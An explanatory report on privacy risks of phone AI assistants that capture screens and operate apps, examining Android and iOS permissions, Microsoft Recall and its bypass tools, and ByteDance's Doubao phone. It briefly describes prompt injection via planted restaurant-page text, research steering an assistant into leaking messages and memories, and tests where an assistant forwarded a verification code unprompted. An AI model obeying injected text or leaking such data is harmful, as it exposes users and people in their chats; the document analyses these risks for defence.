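# Privacy risks of phone AI assistants that read the screen and act across apps

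## How a phone assistant sees the screen and acts

A phone AI assistant is a generative AI system that answers requests using the owner's data and can operate other apps for them. Some assistants come with the operating system, and others are apps that people install. Phone makers have been building assistants into their phones since 2024. *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Google's Gemini could order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps, and Apple's Siri AI could interpret what was on an iPhone's screen.

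An assistant that works across apps needs access to data from those apps, which makes it useful but also creates the privacy risk. Phone operating systems are designed to keep each app's data separate. Much of the data the assistant reads is also about people who never chose to use it, such as the other person in a chat.

### The sandbox and the permission prompt

Every app on an Android phone or an iPhone runs in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' data. Android's documentation page *Application Sandbox* explains that the system gives each app its own user ID, as if each app were a different person with an account on a shared computer, and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation, so an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to break out of the sandbox.

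The first time an app tries to reach a protected resource outside its sandbox, such as the user's photos or location, the operating system asks the user for permission. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, call this "ask on first use". Android users can refuse, allow access once, or allow it from then on. iPhone users can refuse or allow access, with a "once" option for location. An iPhone prompt must include the developer's reason for asking, while an Android prompt names the resource without giving a reason. Neither Apple nor Google can check what a developer's servers do with the data afterwards, so the privacy declarations in their app stores depend on developers reporting accurately.

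Despite its faults, this scheme keeps each grant fairly narrow, so a grant for photos covers only photos. Screen reading, which means capturing what is on the display so that a model can interpret it, doesn't fit the scheme. The sandbox separates stored files and running processes, but it doesn't hide the display, because most apps are meant to show data to the owner. Software that can read the display can therefore get messages, a bank balance and calendar entries through one grant, without requesting access from each app. What the grant covers depends on what the owner or the assistant opens after it is given.

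### Five ways to get at an app's content

*Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) lists several ways an assistant might reach an app's data, including the screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces. Whittaker is president of Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Its developers spent months on forensic work to find out how the built-in assistants get at app data, because the documentation is so thin. Outside accounts of what those assistants do are therefore partly reconstructed.

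The simplest way for an assistant to see the screen is to take a screenshot, which works in almost any app and requires nothing from the app's developer. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists ten AI systems that operate phones, and all ten take screenshots. Four of them also use a structured description of the screen. Those four completed between 76.7 and 84.5 percent of the tasks in a standard Android test, compared with 65.9 to 75.0 percent for the other six. The systems run on different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests why an assistant's developer might want both kinds of input.

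Android developers can keep an app's window out of screenshots by setting a flag called FLAG_SECURE. Screenshots of the window then come out blank, and the system won't show it on a television or projector. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* lists banking apps and password managers as typical users of the flag. According to that page, the flag is unreliable against overlay attacks, in which another app draws over the window. On Android 11 and older, it helps reliably on only about 70 percent of devices, because on some phones other software can record keyboard taps. The flag also blocks screenshots taken by the phone's owner.

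The structured description comes from Android's accessibility system. Accessibility services support tools such as screen readers, which speak the contents of the display to blind users. As Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service* explains, the system notifies the service when something changes on the screen, and the service can then read each element in a tree of buttons, lists and pieces of text. It can also click, scroll, swipe and press Back. Android Developers' *AccessibilityService* restricts these services to helping people with disabilities, and the user has to turn each one on in the phone's settings. After that, a service with the right configuration can read whichever window is active. The configuration can limit a service to particular apps, but the service's developer writes it. Whittaker complains that installed agents such as Meta's Muse use these settings as a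 "skeleton key".

Marking a window as secure blocks screenshots of it, but an accessibility service can still read its text through the tree of on-screen elements. A service that tries to take a screenshot of the window gets an error, while a screen reader can use the tree to read a banking app aloud, so a blank screenshot does not prove that the text stayed private.

Notifications carry text out of an app before anyone opens it. The app passes the sender's name, and often the message, to the operating system, which shows them in a banner over whatever else is on the display. A screenshot of one app can therefore contain a message from another. The system may also keep a copy of the text outside the app that is supposed to delete it. Techlore's *Your Deleted Signal Messages Were Never Really Gone* describes how iPhones cached notification text after the original messages had expired, which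 let police forensic tools recover Signal messages until Apple fixed the problem in iOS 26.4.2. That case did not involve an assistant.

A search index can include content that is not on the screen. Android Developers' *Gemini Nano* describes tools that let an app convert its text and images into embeddings and search them by meaning. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. A query about dinner could therefore return a message from last spring about a pizzeria, even if nobody has opened it since. Whether an assistant can query such an index depends on what the app or the operating system shares with it.

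The most orderly method is for apps to offer functions that an assistant can call. On Android, developers can do this through AppFunctions. A developer declares a function such as "create note" and describes it in ordinary language. The phone keeps a register of these functions, from which the assistant picks one and fills in the details. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, calling another app's functions requires a privileged permission that Android grants only to authorised system assistants. In one of the page's examples, a user asks the assistant to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls a search function in the email app, then a function in the list app. It receives the matching emails without needing a screenshot of the inbox. The Android Developers Blog (2026) reported in May on early tests with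 the messaging app KakaoTalk, in which users could send messages or start voice calls this way.

Developers choose whether to offer functions to the assistant, but declining does not by itself keep the assistant out of their apps. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced a companion framework that lets the assistant use the ordinary buttons and menus of apps that offer no functions, without any work by the developer. Google began with a curated selection of food delivery, grocery and ride apps.

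### Capture, decide, act, repeat

App automation, in which the assistant works through an app's buttons and menus, runs as a loop. Software on the phone captures the screen and passes the capture to a model, along with the user's request and usually some record of the steps so far. The model returns an action, such as tapping a particular button or typing a name into a search box. The phone carries out the action, and the software captures the changed screen. The loop repeats until the task is finished or the assistant hands control back to the user.

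An assistant can capture many screenshots while carrying out one request. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 241 recorded tasks on Android phones and PCs, with 4,080 screenshots, or about 17 per task. About 23 percent of the tasks crossed from one app into another. The user chooses the task, but the assistant's loop of reading the screen and acting determines which screens are captured.

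### Where the processing happens

The model in the middle of the loop can run in three kinds of place.

Some data can be processed on the phone itself. Google's small model Gemini Nano runs inside an Android system service named AICore. According to Android Developers, AICore isolates each request, has no direct internet access, and keeps no record of the input or output. In *About Android AICore*, Google promises that personal data never goes to the cloud for the features it lists, including smart replies, scam detection, translation and summaries of recordings. The promise covers only those features, not everything branded Gemini. A phone can only run a fairly small model, and Google also offers developers a hybrid mode that sends requests to a larger cloud model when Gemini Nano is unavailable. The same app feature may therefore run locally on one phone and in the cloud on another.

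The larger models run on ordinary cloud servers. Cen and colleagues point out that operating a phone from screenshots often takes more computing power than the phone has, so the images go to the model provider. Some providers keep such data for up to 30 days by default in abuse-monitoring logs, and keep some stored conversations for longer. The operator of an ordinary server can technically read what arrives, so the user relies on the operator's policy and the law for protection.

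A confidential cloud tries to replace that trust with hardware. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) compares this hardware to a lockbox. A program goes in, followed by the data, and only the result comes out. Even the server's owner should not be able to watch or alter the program while it runs. Some designs add remote attestation, which is evidence of exactly which program is in the box, and a phone can demand that evidence before it sends anything. Apple's cloud for Siri AI is a prominent system of this general kind. Whittaker objects that the approach is not a complete solution and still leaves companies to decide how much privacy anyone gets. The objection seems largely fair, because a lockbox limits who can read the data after it arrives but doesn't address whether the assistant should have captured it.

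These distinctions matter when a company describes something as "on-device". Knodel and colleagues separate the app, the assistant and the model, and note that an app on the phone can use a model running elsewhere. McCullough calls AppFunctions an on-device solution, which is accurate for the functions themselves. When someone asks Gemini for pictures of their cat, the Samsung Gallery function that fetches them runs on the phone. The term doesn't specify where the model that interpreted the request runs. In app automation, many systems plan remotely and carry out the taps locally, according to Wang and colleagues. An assistant can therefore have its icon, permissions and tapping on the phone but still send every screenshot off it.

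### What encryption does not cover

Messaging apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles the message, the company's servers pass along the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it with a secret key that exists only on that phone. Nobody in between should be able to learn anything about the content.

But the recipient has to read the message, so the app must decrypt it and display it as ordinary text. Encryption doesn't protect the displayed text, so an assistant that captures the screen can read the message without breaking the encryption. If the assistant's model runs in the cloud, a readable copy of the message goes there. Knodel and colleagues argue that no technical measure could fully prevent this, since anyone who can read a message can show it to someone else.

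Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* observes that your contacts could always take screenshots of your messages and store them with a cloud company, and calls this a human trust problem that AI amplifies. This view has some merit, but Knodel and colleagues point out that a friend who shows your letter around has usually decided to do so, whereas a company can set up phones to send copies automatically, with no decision by either person in the conversation. Even if you trust Ana to be discreet, the default settings on her phone may share your messages, and most people have no idea what those settings are.

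### Booking the restaurant

Suppose a user gives a typical request to an assistant that works from screenshots: "Book the restaurant Ana just suggested." CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* reports a similar example from Whittaker, in which an agent that coordinates an event needs access to the user's calendar, browser, payment method and private messages.

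| Screen | What the booking needs | What else the capture contains | Whose data it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of chats | Which chat is Ana's | Names and latest lines from ten other chats | The people in those chats |
| Chat with Ana | The restaurant's name and perhaps the day | Ana's earlier messages, one of them about her father's hospital appointment | Ana and her father |
| The same chat, with a notification banner across the top | Nothing | A message from the user's sister, asking to borrow money | The sister |
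| Calendar | Whether Friday evening is free | A therapy session, a job interview, a colleague's sick leave | The user and the colleague |
| Booking app | The restaurant and a free table | Current location, home address, past bookings | The user and anyone who shares the address |
| Payment page | One card, to hold the table | Other saved cards, the billing address, a partner's name | The user and the partner |

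The task requires some of this data. A booking with a deposit, for example, needs a card. Wang and colleagues label each piece of private data in their screenshots by whether the task needs it. But the task needs only about one fact from each screen and nothing from the banner.

A secure window might blank the payment page, and the user would then have to finish the booking by hand. The messaging app determines whether the chat has similar protection. App functions would reduce the exposure further, since a calendar function could return only the fact that Friday is free. The size of the reduction depends on what the developer chooses to return. The sample email function in Google's documentation returns a list of matching email summaries, so a similar function searching for "Ana" could return her father's appointment along with the restaurant.

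Two of the errand's four risks are collection and retention. Collection happens when the sister's message is captured in an image that goes to a model, even if nobody ever looks at the image. Retention concerns how long copies are kept and where. Ana may have set her messages to disappear after an hour, but if the provider logs a screenshot of them, it keeps that screenshot for as long as its own schedule specifies.

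Inference means drawing a conclusion about a person from data that does not state it. Radway and colleagues give the example of inferring that a shopper who buys prenatal vitamins and maternity clothes is probably pregnant. They also found that people use the organisation field in their contacts to record how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder". In the restaurant case, the therapy session, job interview and home address might each be harmless alone but together reveal a good deal about the user's current circumstances. Permission prompts don't warn users about this because they list only the data, not what someone could infer from it.

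The remaining risk is misuse by an attacker. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), Whittaker says an agent's access to Signal contacts and messages "is an attack vector". An attacker might steal stored captures. They might also use prompt injection, which means planting text on the restaurant's page that the model then follows as if the user had typed it.

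A safeguard against one of these risks may do little about another. Deleting data quickly shortens how long it is kept but doesn't prevent its collection. Running the model on the phone keeps Ana's messages off a company's servers, but a planted instruction could still cause the assistant to open the chat and send what it finds to someone else.

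## Microsoft Recall and the stored record of a screen

Recall is a Windows PC feature that saves pictures of the screen so that the owner can search them later. It doesn't run on phones or operate other apps, but it is relevant here because it keeps its captures long after the owner has moved on. Researchers and journalists have also tested it in public since 2024, so there is more outside evidence about its safeguards than about those of most phone assistants.

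### The first design

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for its Copilot+ PCs, laptops with a chip for running AI models locally. *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a news report that Recall would record app activity, communications in live meetings and website visits.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont got an early version of Recall running and described how it worked in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds. Text-recognition software on the PC then extracted the words and wrote them into a database in the user's folder. Someone who had once looked at a red sofa online could search for "sofa" and find the page. Recall was on by default, and buyers had to click through options during setup to turn it off.

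ITPro's *New Microsoft Recall feature is a 'security nightmare'* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued the information would be safe because everything happened on the device. Beaumont agreed that the processing was local, but found that the database was plain text he could read without administrator rights, even from another user's account on the same PC.

Windows can encrypt a laptop's disk, but once the owner signs in, it decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware, so an attacker doesn't need to break the encryption. Beaumont tested this with an infostealer, a common type of malware that sends passwords and other data to criminals. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then the infostealer had taken his Recall data. The text from several days of use took up only about 90 kilobytes, so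 an attacker could copy months of it in seconds.

Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that automatically extracted the database and screenshots. He summed it up as "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed" (GeekWire, 2026).

Beaumont found that the database also kept deleted emails and chat messages, along with messages that the sender had set to disappear. Recall skipped private windows in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google Chrome. In an earlier post, Beaumont quoted Microsoft's guidance that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers.

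On 7 June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would make Recall off by default and add encryption, as Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported. It still planned to release a preview on 18 June, but on 13 June it dropped that plan and limited Recall to Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. They received the redesigned version in November, and other owners of Copilot+ PCs began to get it in April 2025.

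### What Microsoft rebuilt

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) set out the new design. Each user of a PC now has to opt in before Windows saves any snapshots (Microsoft's word for the screenshots) of their screen. Users can also remove Recall entirely.

Recall encrypts each snapshot with its own key. It also encrypts the search index, because the embeddings in it could reveal what was on the screen. A security chip in the PC protects the keys and ties them to the user's sign-in identity, so another user of the same PC can't use them.

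Recall decrypts and searches its data inside an enclave, a walled-off area of memory that neither the rest of Windows nor an administrator can read. When the owner searches, the enclave releases only the results. The Recall window that displays them runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft's design treats it as untrusted.

The owner must sign in with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that can recognise a face or fingerprint, to open Recall or change its settings. Access expires after a time, and Recall limits repeated requests. SecurityWeek compares this to a password manager, which also locks again after a session. Setting up Recall requires a face or fingerprint, but after that a PIN also works. Microsoft says it allows the PIN so that people don't lose their data if a sensor breaks.

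Recall also has filters meant to keep some content out of the store. It doesn't save private browsing in supported browsers, and users can exclude particular apps and websites. Another filter, on by default, looks for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* warns that parts of an excluded website can still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history or in a page embedded in another site.

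Microsoft's security team spent months testing the design, and the company also hired an outside firm to test it. The redesign substantially repaired the 2024 faults. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, a reporter tried to open the new database and screenshot files directly and couldn't. But Dray Agha of the security company Huntress told The Register's *Tested* (2025) that attackers had previously exploited weaknesses in enclaves, so the protection depends on people installing updates.

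### What the filters caught

Tom's Hardware tested the sensitive-information filter soon after the preview returned. The filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops but failed on a card number typed into Notepad next to the words "Capital One Visa", a loan application containing a Social Security number, and a home-made web page that explicitly asked for a card number.

The Register ran a wider test in August 2025 and found the filter better but still unreliable.

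| On the screen | What the filter kept out | What Recall saved |
|---|---|---|
| Bank website | The page with account and routing numbers | The balance and a list of deposits |
| Home-made card form | The form with wording such as "Enter payment info" | The same details after the tester removed that wording |
| Passwords | Chrome's password manager, and a text file containing the words "username" and "password" | A list of usernames and passwords without those words |
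| Social Security number in a Word document | All but the first three digits, when labelled "My SS#:" | Every digit, when labelled "Soc:" |
| Photo of a passport | The photo in full view | The photo partly covered by another window |

The pattern suggests that the filter relies heavily on the words around a number. Individual reporters ran only a few trials, which show that the filter can fail on ordinary material but not how often it does. Microsoft never claimed the filter was perfect and has asked users to report what it misses.

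A better filter of this type would still leave most private material in the store, because it only detects certain kinds of numbers and credentials. It would miss a message about a friend's illness, for example. Users can exclude a whole app, but they have to think of it beforehand.

Some universities decided the remaining risk was too high. In April 2025, shortly before the public release, the University of Pennsylvania warned that Recall posed "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges". John Mulhern, who wrote the notice, said the university blocks Recall on compatible PCs in one of its centrally managed groups and urges its other administrators to do the same. The university had no other significant objection to Copilot+ PCs. The University at Buffalo's *Own a Copilot+ PC?* recommends turning Recall off.

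### After the owner signs in

In April 2026, Hagenah released a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, aimed at the redesigned version. PC Gamer reports that he praised Recall's storage as "rock solid". But he found that once the owner has signed in to Recall, the enclave releases data to an ordinary Windows process so that the owner can see it, and other software running in the owner's account can get the data there. According to TechSpot, the tool doesn't need administrator rights or have to break the encryption.

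Microsoft replied that this is not a vulnerability. It argued that the owner has authorised the access, that the authorisation expires, and that limits on repeated requests reduce what a malicious program could do. PC Gamer adds that the tool doesn't force Windows to do anything it doesn't already do, and that a full fix would probably mean changing the foundations of the operating system. Traditional Windows programs aren't separated as strictly as phone apps, so a program running in someone's account can generally reach much of what that person can.

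Whether this reply is good enough depends on the attacker.

A thief who steals a locked laptop gets encrypted files without usable keys, and Hagenah's finding doesn't change that. The thief's best hope is to know or guess the PIN. Beaumont acknowledged that disk encryption already gave much of this protection in 2024, but pointed out that criminal hackers don't usually come to your house.

If malware is already running in the owner's account, Hagenah has the stronger case. The redesign did make the attack harder, because malware could copy the database at any time in 2024, and now the owner must sign in to Recall first. But people who use Recall will sign in regularly, and a time limit is a weak defence when several days of text can fit into 90 kilobytes. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Hagenah said he could extract the full contents.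 Microsoft had said in 2024 that the time limit would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with a sign-in, so it had told users it was addressing this risk.

Malware in a user's account can already read their files and capture the screen from the day it arrives, but Recall may also give it screens from months before. The owner then loses far more from the same infection, even though Microsoft can reasonably say that no security boundary in Windows failed. A common defence of Recall is that an account with malware in it is already compromised. Beaumont's answer is that criminals infect PCs in bulk and take whatever they can collect automatically.

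A partner who knows the PIN can open Recall without malware or Hagenah's tool. Tom's Hardware and The Register both opened it with a PIN instead of a face scan, including from a second computer using remote-access software. Peter Snyder, a privacy researcher at the browser company Brave, told The Register that an abusive partner could see that someone had visited websites offering support or a way to escape. That person might clear their browser history without thinking of Recall. Microsoft shows an icon while Recall is saving snapshots, but it helps only if the person notices it and knows what it means.

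### Local storage as a target

Microsoft says that it can't view anyone's snapshots and doesn't share them with other companies. This is an advantage over an assistant that sends screenshots to a cloud server, where the company running it could read them.

But local storage also gives attackers something new to steal. Most of what appears on a screen used to leave only scattered traces, or none. Recall stores it in one place, sorted by time and searchable. Beaumont gives the example of an insurance company whose employees look up customers on PCs with Recall. An attacker could collect customer records from those PCs without entering the company's main systems, and the company might not notice.

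Making Recall opt-in gives a choice to the PC's owner, but not to the people in those records or the friends whose messages appear on the screen. Some developers have therefore acted on their users' behalf. Signal blocked Recall in May 2025, a step Schneier discussed in *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*. Brave now labels every tab as private so that Recall skips it.

Keeping fewer snapshots would help against all three attackers, while encryption stops the thief and hinders the malware but does nothing about the partner with the PIN. If Recall keeps a week of snapshots instead of three months, each attacker can get at most a week. Users can already set a time limit and a maximum amount of disk space, and Recall deletes the oldest snapshots when that space runs out. Users can also delete everything from a particular app, website or period. But keeping less makes Recall less useful for its main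 purpose of finding things seen earlier, such as a page from last spring.

### Recall in late 2026

Recall remains opt-in, and GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs could run it. Windows Central's *You won* had reported in January, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered the current version a failure and was looking for ways to develop the idea further, possibly under another name. In November, FinanzNachrichten's *Windows 11* (2026) reported that Microsoft apparently planned to roll Recall out more widely after some changes.

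Microsoft is also testing a separate app called Context Vault, or Project Pantheon. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes it as a searchable memory in which users choose each web page, file or recording to save, with no automatic screenshots. He found no evidence that it will replace Recall, and Microsoft hasn't announced a release.

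Because the user chooses each item, the store should be much smaller and less likely to pick up a stranger's message by accident. But Context Vault gives up some of Recall's main privacy advantage. According to WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026), it uses AI models in the cloud and lets outside services such as ChatGPT and Claude read what the user has saved. It is still unclear how those cloud models would handle personal data. Microsoft is reportedly considering encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them.

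## The Doubao phone and the apps that blocked it

Unlike Recall, which only saves what appears on the screen, the assistant on the Doubao phone reads the screen and operates other companies' apps. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, launched the phone with the phone maker ZTE on 1 December 2025 and named the assistant after its AI model, Doubao. Within days, several of China's biggest apps had blocked the assistant. ByteDance replied that users had agreed to what it did, so much of the dispute is about whether their agreement was enough.

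### The first two weeks

The phone is officially called the Nubia M153. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, reported that it cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was sold only to developers and people in the industry. Its owner could ask aloud for a booking, an online order or a reply to a message, and the assistant would switch between apps to do it. Counterpoint Research's *Doubao AI Smartphone’s Rise Challenges Existing App Ecosystems* puts the first batch at around 30,000 phones, which sold out quickly. That is a tiny number in China, so the apps were reacting more to what the phone might lead to than to its actual users.

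WeChat, owned by ByteDance's rival Tencent, combines messaging with payments, shopping and bookings, and is difficult to live without in China. When owners used the assistant to run WeChat, the app reported "an abnormality in the login environment" and logged them out. The Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps showed messages telling them to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat said it had taken no deliberate action and that its security controls may simply have reacted. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and its payments arm Alipay also blocked the phone.

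ByteDance soon gave way and disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, and later limited what it could do in financial and gaming apps, citing security and fairness, Caixin Global (2025) reported. In a statement on 5 December, it promised to adjust the assistant's abilities in certain situations, but also called for protecting users' lawful right to use AI, according to China Daily (2025).

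Chinese media then reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives. TechNode (2025) reported that a source familiar with the matter denied this. Sacks, who visited Beijing shortly after the launch, heard from people in the industry that regulators were watching how the phone worked in practice before deciding whether to intervene.

### One permission to touch, others to see

The permission at the centre of the dispute, INJECT_EVENTS, lets software send taps, swipes and key presses to Android as if the user had made them. Ordinary apps cannot obtain this system-level permission. Ma (2025), in *What If ByteDance’s Doubao AI Smartphone Belonged to Tencent?*, explains that the phone maker used its private signing key to make the assistant part of the operating system. ByteDance's role goes beyond supplying the assistant, as owners also sign in to the phone with a Doubao account instead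 of the phone maker's, which the Chinese newspaper article *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025) points out.

The owner doesn't have to turn on the INJECT_EVENTS permission in Android's settings, as they would an accessibility service, because the phone maker has already granted it. Any request for consent therefore comes from ByteDance's own software.

INJECT_EVENTS only lets the assistant simulate touches. Capturing the screen takes other permissions, although Li and colleagues, Ma and Sacks all describe INJECT_EVENTS as letting the assistant read the screen too. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) list the permissions separately in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, a security study of the assistant done at Tsinghua University. The component that operates apps also holds CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT and READ_FRAME_BUFFER, which gives access to the picture the phone has drawn for the display. The same component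 can open an app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in the phone's memory. The assistant can then work in one app while the owner looks at another, so the owner may never see the pages it captures.

CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT caused particular alarm because its name suggests that it defeats secure windows, the protected pages that come out blank in screenshots. Comments in Android's source code, quoted in the developer's article *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*, show that it can. Android normally blanks a secure window on a virtual display, but software with this permission can create a virtual display that counts as secure and shows the window in full. According to the comments, whoever creates such a display promises to take reasonable measures, such as encryption, to stop anyone intercepting or recording what it shows. When the developer tested this with a screen-mirroring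 tool, the page for setting the phone's unlock pattern stayed hidden on an ordinary virtual display but was visible on a secure one.

Holding the permission doesn't prove that the assistant used it to look at bank pages, though one widely discussed video made roughly that accusation. According to Sohu Tech Products' *Inside the AI Phone*, the video's creator claimed that the assistant reads the graphics memory directly and streams low-resolution pictures to the cloud. ByteDance answered such videos on 13 December, saying that the assistant uses Android's normal screenshot function, obeys the secure mark that apps set, and can't capture a bank's security keyboard, according to GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025).

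The Tsinghua tests support ByteDance on this point. When the assistant reached a protected page, its screenshot failed and it told the user so. Zou and colleagues describe the component's permissions as a "God Mode" that can capture secure screens. The two findings are compatible because the tests recorded what the assistant did, not everything its permissions allow. But owners had to rely on ByteDance's programming to keep the assistant from capturing protected pages, and a software update could change that programming. Android itself would have blocked an ordinary app from capturing them.

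### What left the phone

The Chinese security company DARKNAVY analysed the phone and found that the assistant sometimes takes a screenshot, compresses it and uploads it to a cloud server. Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026), which summarises the analysis, adds that some developers do not block screenshots in sensitive apps, so the uploaded images can contain private data.

ByteDance doesn't dispute that it uploads screenshots. It says the assistant takes them only after the user gives an instruction, and that its servers use them to understand the screen and plan the next step but don't keep them or use them for training. Sacks cites a similar account from an industry expert in the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, according to which the phone uploads an image at each step of tasks that need planning, and data from a new task overwrites the old.

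ByteDance described its safeguards more fully in a white paper, which Phala, a confidential-computing company, translated in *Doubao Phone* (2025). Some models run on the phone, including those that extract text from the owner's pictures and help search local data. For some requests that involve private data and must go to the cloud, the system replaces the account and device numbers with pseudonyms. It also tries to recognise and mask identifying details before the model receives them. The phone and the server agree on a one-time encryption key for the session, and ByteDance says it destroys the key and the data once the model has finished.

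These measures are sensible, but they depend on the software recognising what is private. Replacing the owner's account number doesn't hide a friend's name in the screenshot, so the masking step has to find that name. Recall's filter was unreliable at a similar task.

Outsiders also had little means of checking the deletion. The white paper says that key cloud services run in confidential-computing containers. Remote attestation would let a phone check what software the server is running, but the white paper says ByteDance is still building it "over the long term". It also says that ByteDance keeps necessary interaction data and clears it when it expires. That needn't contradict the promise about screenshots, since ByteDance could delete a screenshot of a bank page while keeping a written answer that gives the balance.

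This distinction may explain a video that alarmed many people in China. A user found their bank balance visible on the Doubao phone and on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. Others repeated the experiment and found card balances, unpaid bills and investment accounts, according to Sacks. The videos don't show that ByteDance kept screenshots or trained a model on them. More likely, the assistant's answers synchronised through the user's account, like any other chat history. Even so, the balance had left the banking app and appeared on devices where the user hadn't meant to show it, which the promise about screen content didn't cover.

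The phone also has a longer-term store called Global Memory, which is off by default. When it is on, the assistant can remember, for example, that the owner likes iced coffee without sugar. The white paper says that owners can choose which apps it records, set hours and places for recording, and delete entries, and that they need the lock-screen password to view the records. ByteDance processes this data on the phone but sends some to the cloud when the phone can't handle it.

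In the talk *When AI starts to take actions*, Shi, a researcher at DARKNAVY, describes weaknesses in such safeguards on an "AI-native smartphone" that the talk's summary does not name. Attackers could steer the phone's assistant into giving access to messages, media and stored memories. The phone's cloud defences improved over time, but one technique still worked in February 2026. Shi also found that tighter security made the assistant less useful.

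### Whose agreement counts

ByteDance said on 3 December that the assistant uses INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent and won't make payments or pass identity checks for the user. The white paper also describes a second confirmation for risky actions, including financial transactions, changes to permissions and the handling of health data.

These controls worked in some of the Tsinghua tests, where the assistant refused to transfer money or delete an email. But in another test, the user asked the assistant to forward the latest message to a contact. The message contained a verification code, which companies send to check that the person signing in is really the customer, and the assistant forwarded it without a warning. The user had consented to the action but had probably not thought about what was in the message, and a person helping with the phone might have asked first.

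There is still a good case for letting users decide what an assistant does with their own data. Sacks sets out the argument that the data belongs to the device's owner, who has already told the assistant to act, so nobody else needs to give permission. Someone who can't see well, or who finds a banking app confusing, might reasonably want an assistant to read out their balance. It would be odd if a bank could forbid this just because it wants people to use its own app.

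But besides storing information for the customer, the bank uses activity on the phone to judge whether the customer is really there. The INJECT_EVENTS permission makes the assistant's taps look like a finger's. The user gives consent to ByteDance, but the bank receives no sign of it. Zou and colleagues point out that Android has no standard way for an assistant to prove its identity to an app. App developers look for automated taps because malware produces them too, so they must either weaken that defence or block the assistant.

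The assistant also failed to recognize fake apps. When the researchers installed counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail, it opened them as if they were real. DARKNAVY also found a timing problem. The assistant chooses a button from a capture of the screen and taps a moment later, so it may press something else if the screen changes in between. Customers can accept these risks for themselves, but banks can bear part of the fraud losses, and a customer can't agree to that on a bank's behalf.

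On the day of the launch, a Chinese industry committee published guidelines under which assistants must not get around an app's verification by imitating the user. The committee also called for "dual authorization", in which both the user and the app give permission, though it acknowledged that a robust system will take time. In principle this works fairly well for the bank, because the bank can decide what it will accept and the user can decide whether to use it.

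It does much less for the other people in a chat. When Ana's friend asks the assistant to find the restaurant Ana suggested, the friend has agreed to the capture and WeChat might agree too, but neither has asked Ana. ByteDance's confirmations, memory settings and delete buttons are for the phone's owner. WeChat's block kept Ana's messages away from the assistant, but the reason WeChat gave was a security risk, not protecting people like Ana.

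Asking everyone in every conversation would not work in practice. Sacks reports that some Chinese experts have instead recommended that phones process chat logs and photo albums locally and never send them to the cloud. That would help Ana even if she didn't know which phone her friend has.

### Protecting users or protecting traffic

Many observers thought that privacy had little to do with the blocks. Ma argues that the fight was over who controls how people reach other services. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum in Beijing that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Someone who wants to buy headphones normally opens Taobao, searches, and sees its recommendations and advertisements. With a Doubao phone, they can ask for the cheapest pair, and the assistant compares shops and places the order. Taobao may still make the sale, but it loses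 the chance to influence the choice.

ByteDance also has a commercial interest, because it owns Douyin, which has a shopping business. Some Chinese experts have proposed competition rules to stop the assistant from sending customers to Douyin.

The commercial explanation fits Taobao best and the banks poorly, because the banks have less to lose from missed advertisements and a lot to lose from fraud. The banks also asked users to turn the assistant off rather than shutting them out for owning the phone. WeChat had both security and commercial motives, because it holds private conversations and payment accounts, and allowing the assistant would have let a direct competitor operate Tencent's most important product.

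WeChat users had reported a few weeks earlier that Tencent might have stopped Huawei's assistant, Celia, from starting calls. If so, Tencent's caution wasn't only about ByteDance. Its motive is still unclear, because a company would resist every phone maker's assistant whether it wanted to keep its app's traffic or was worried about security.

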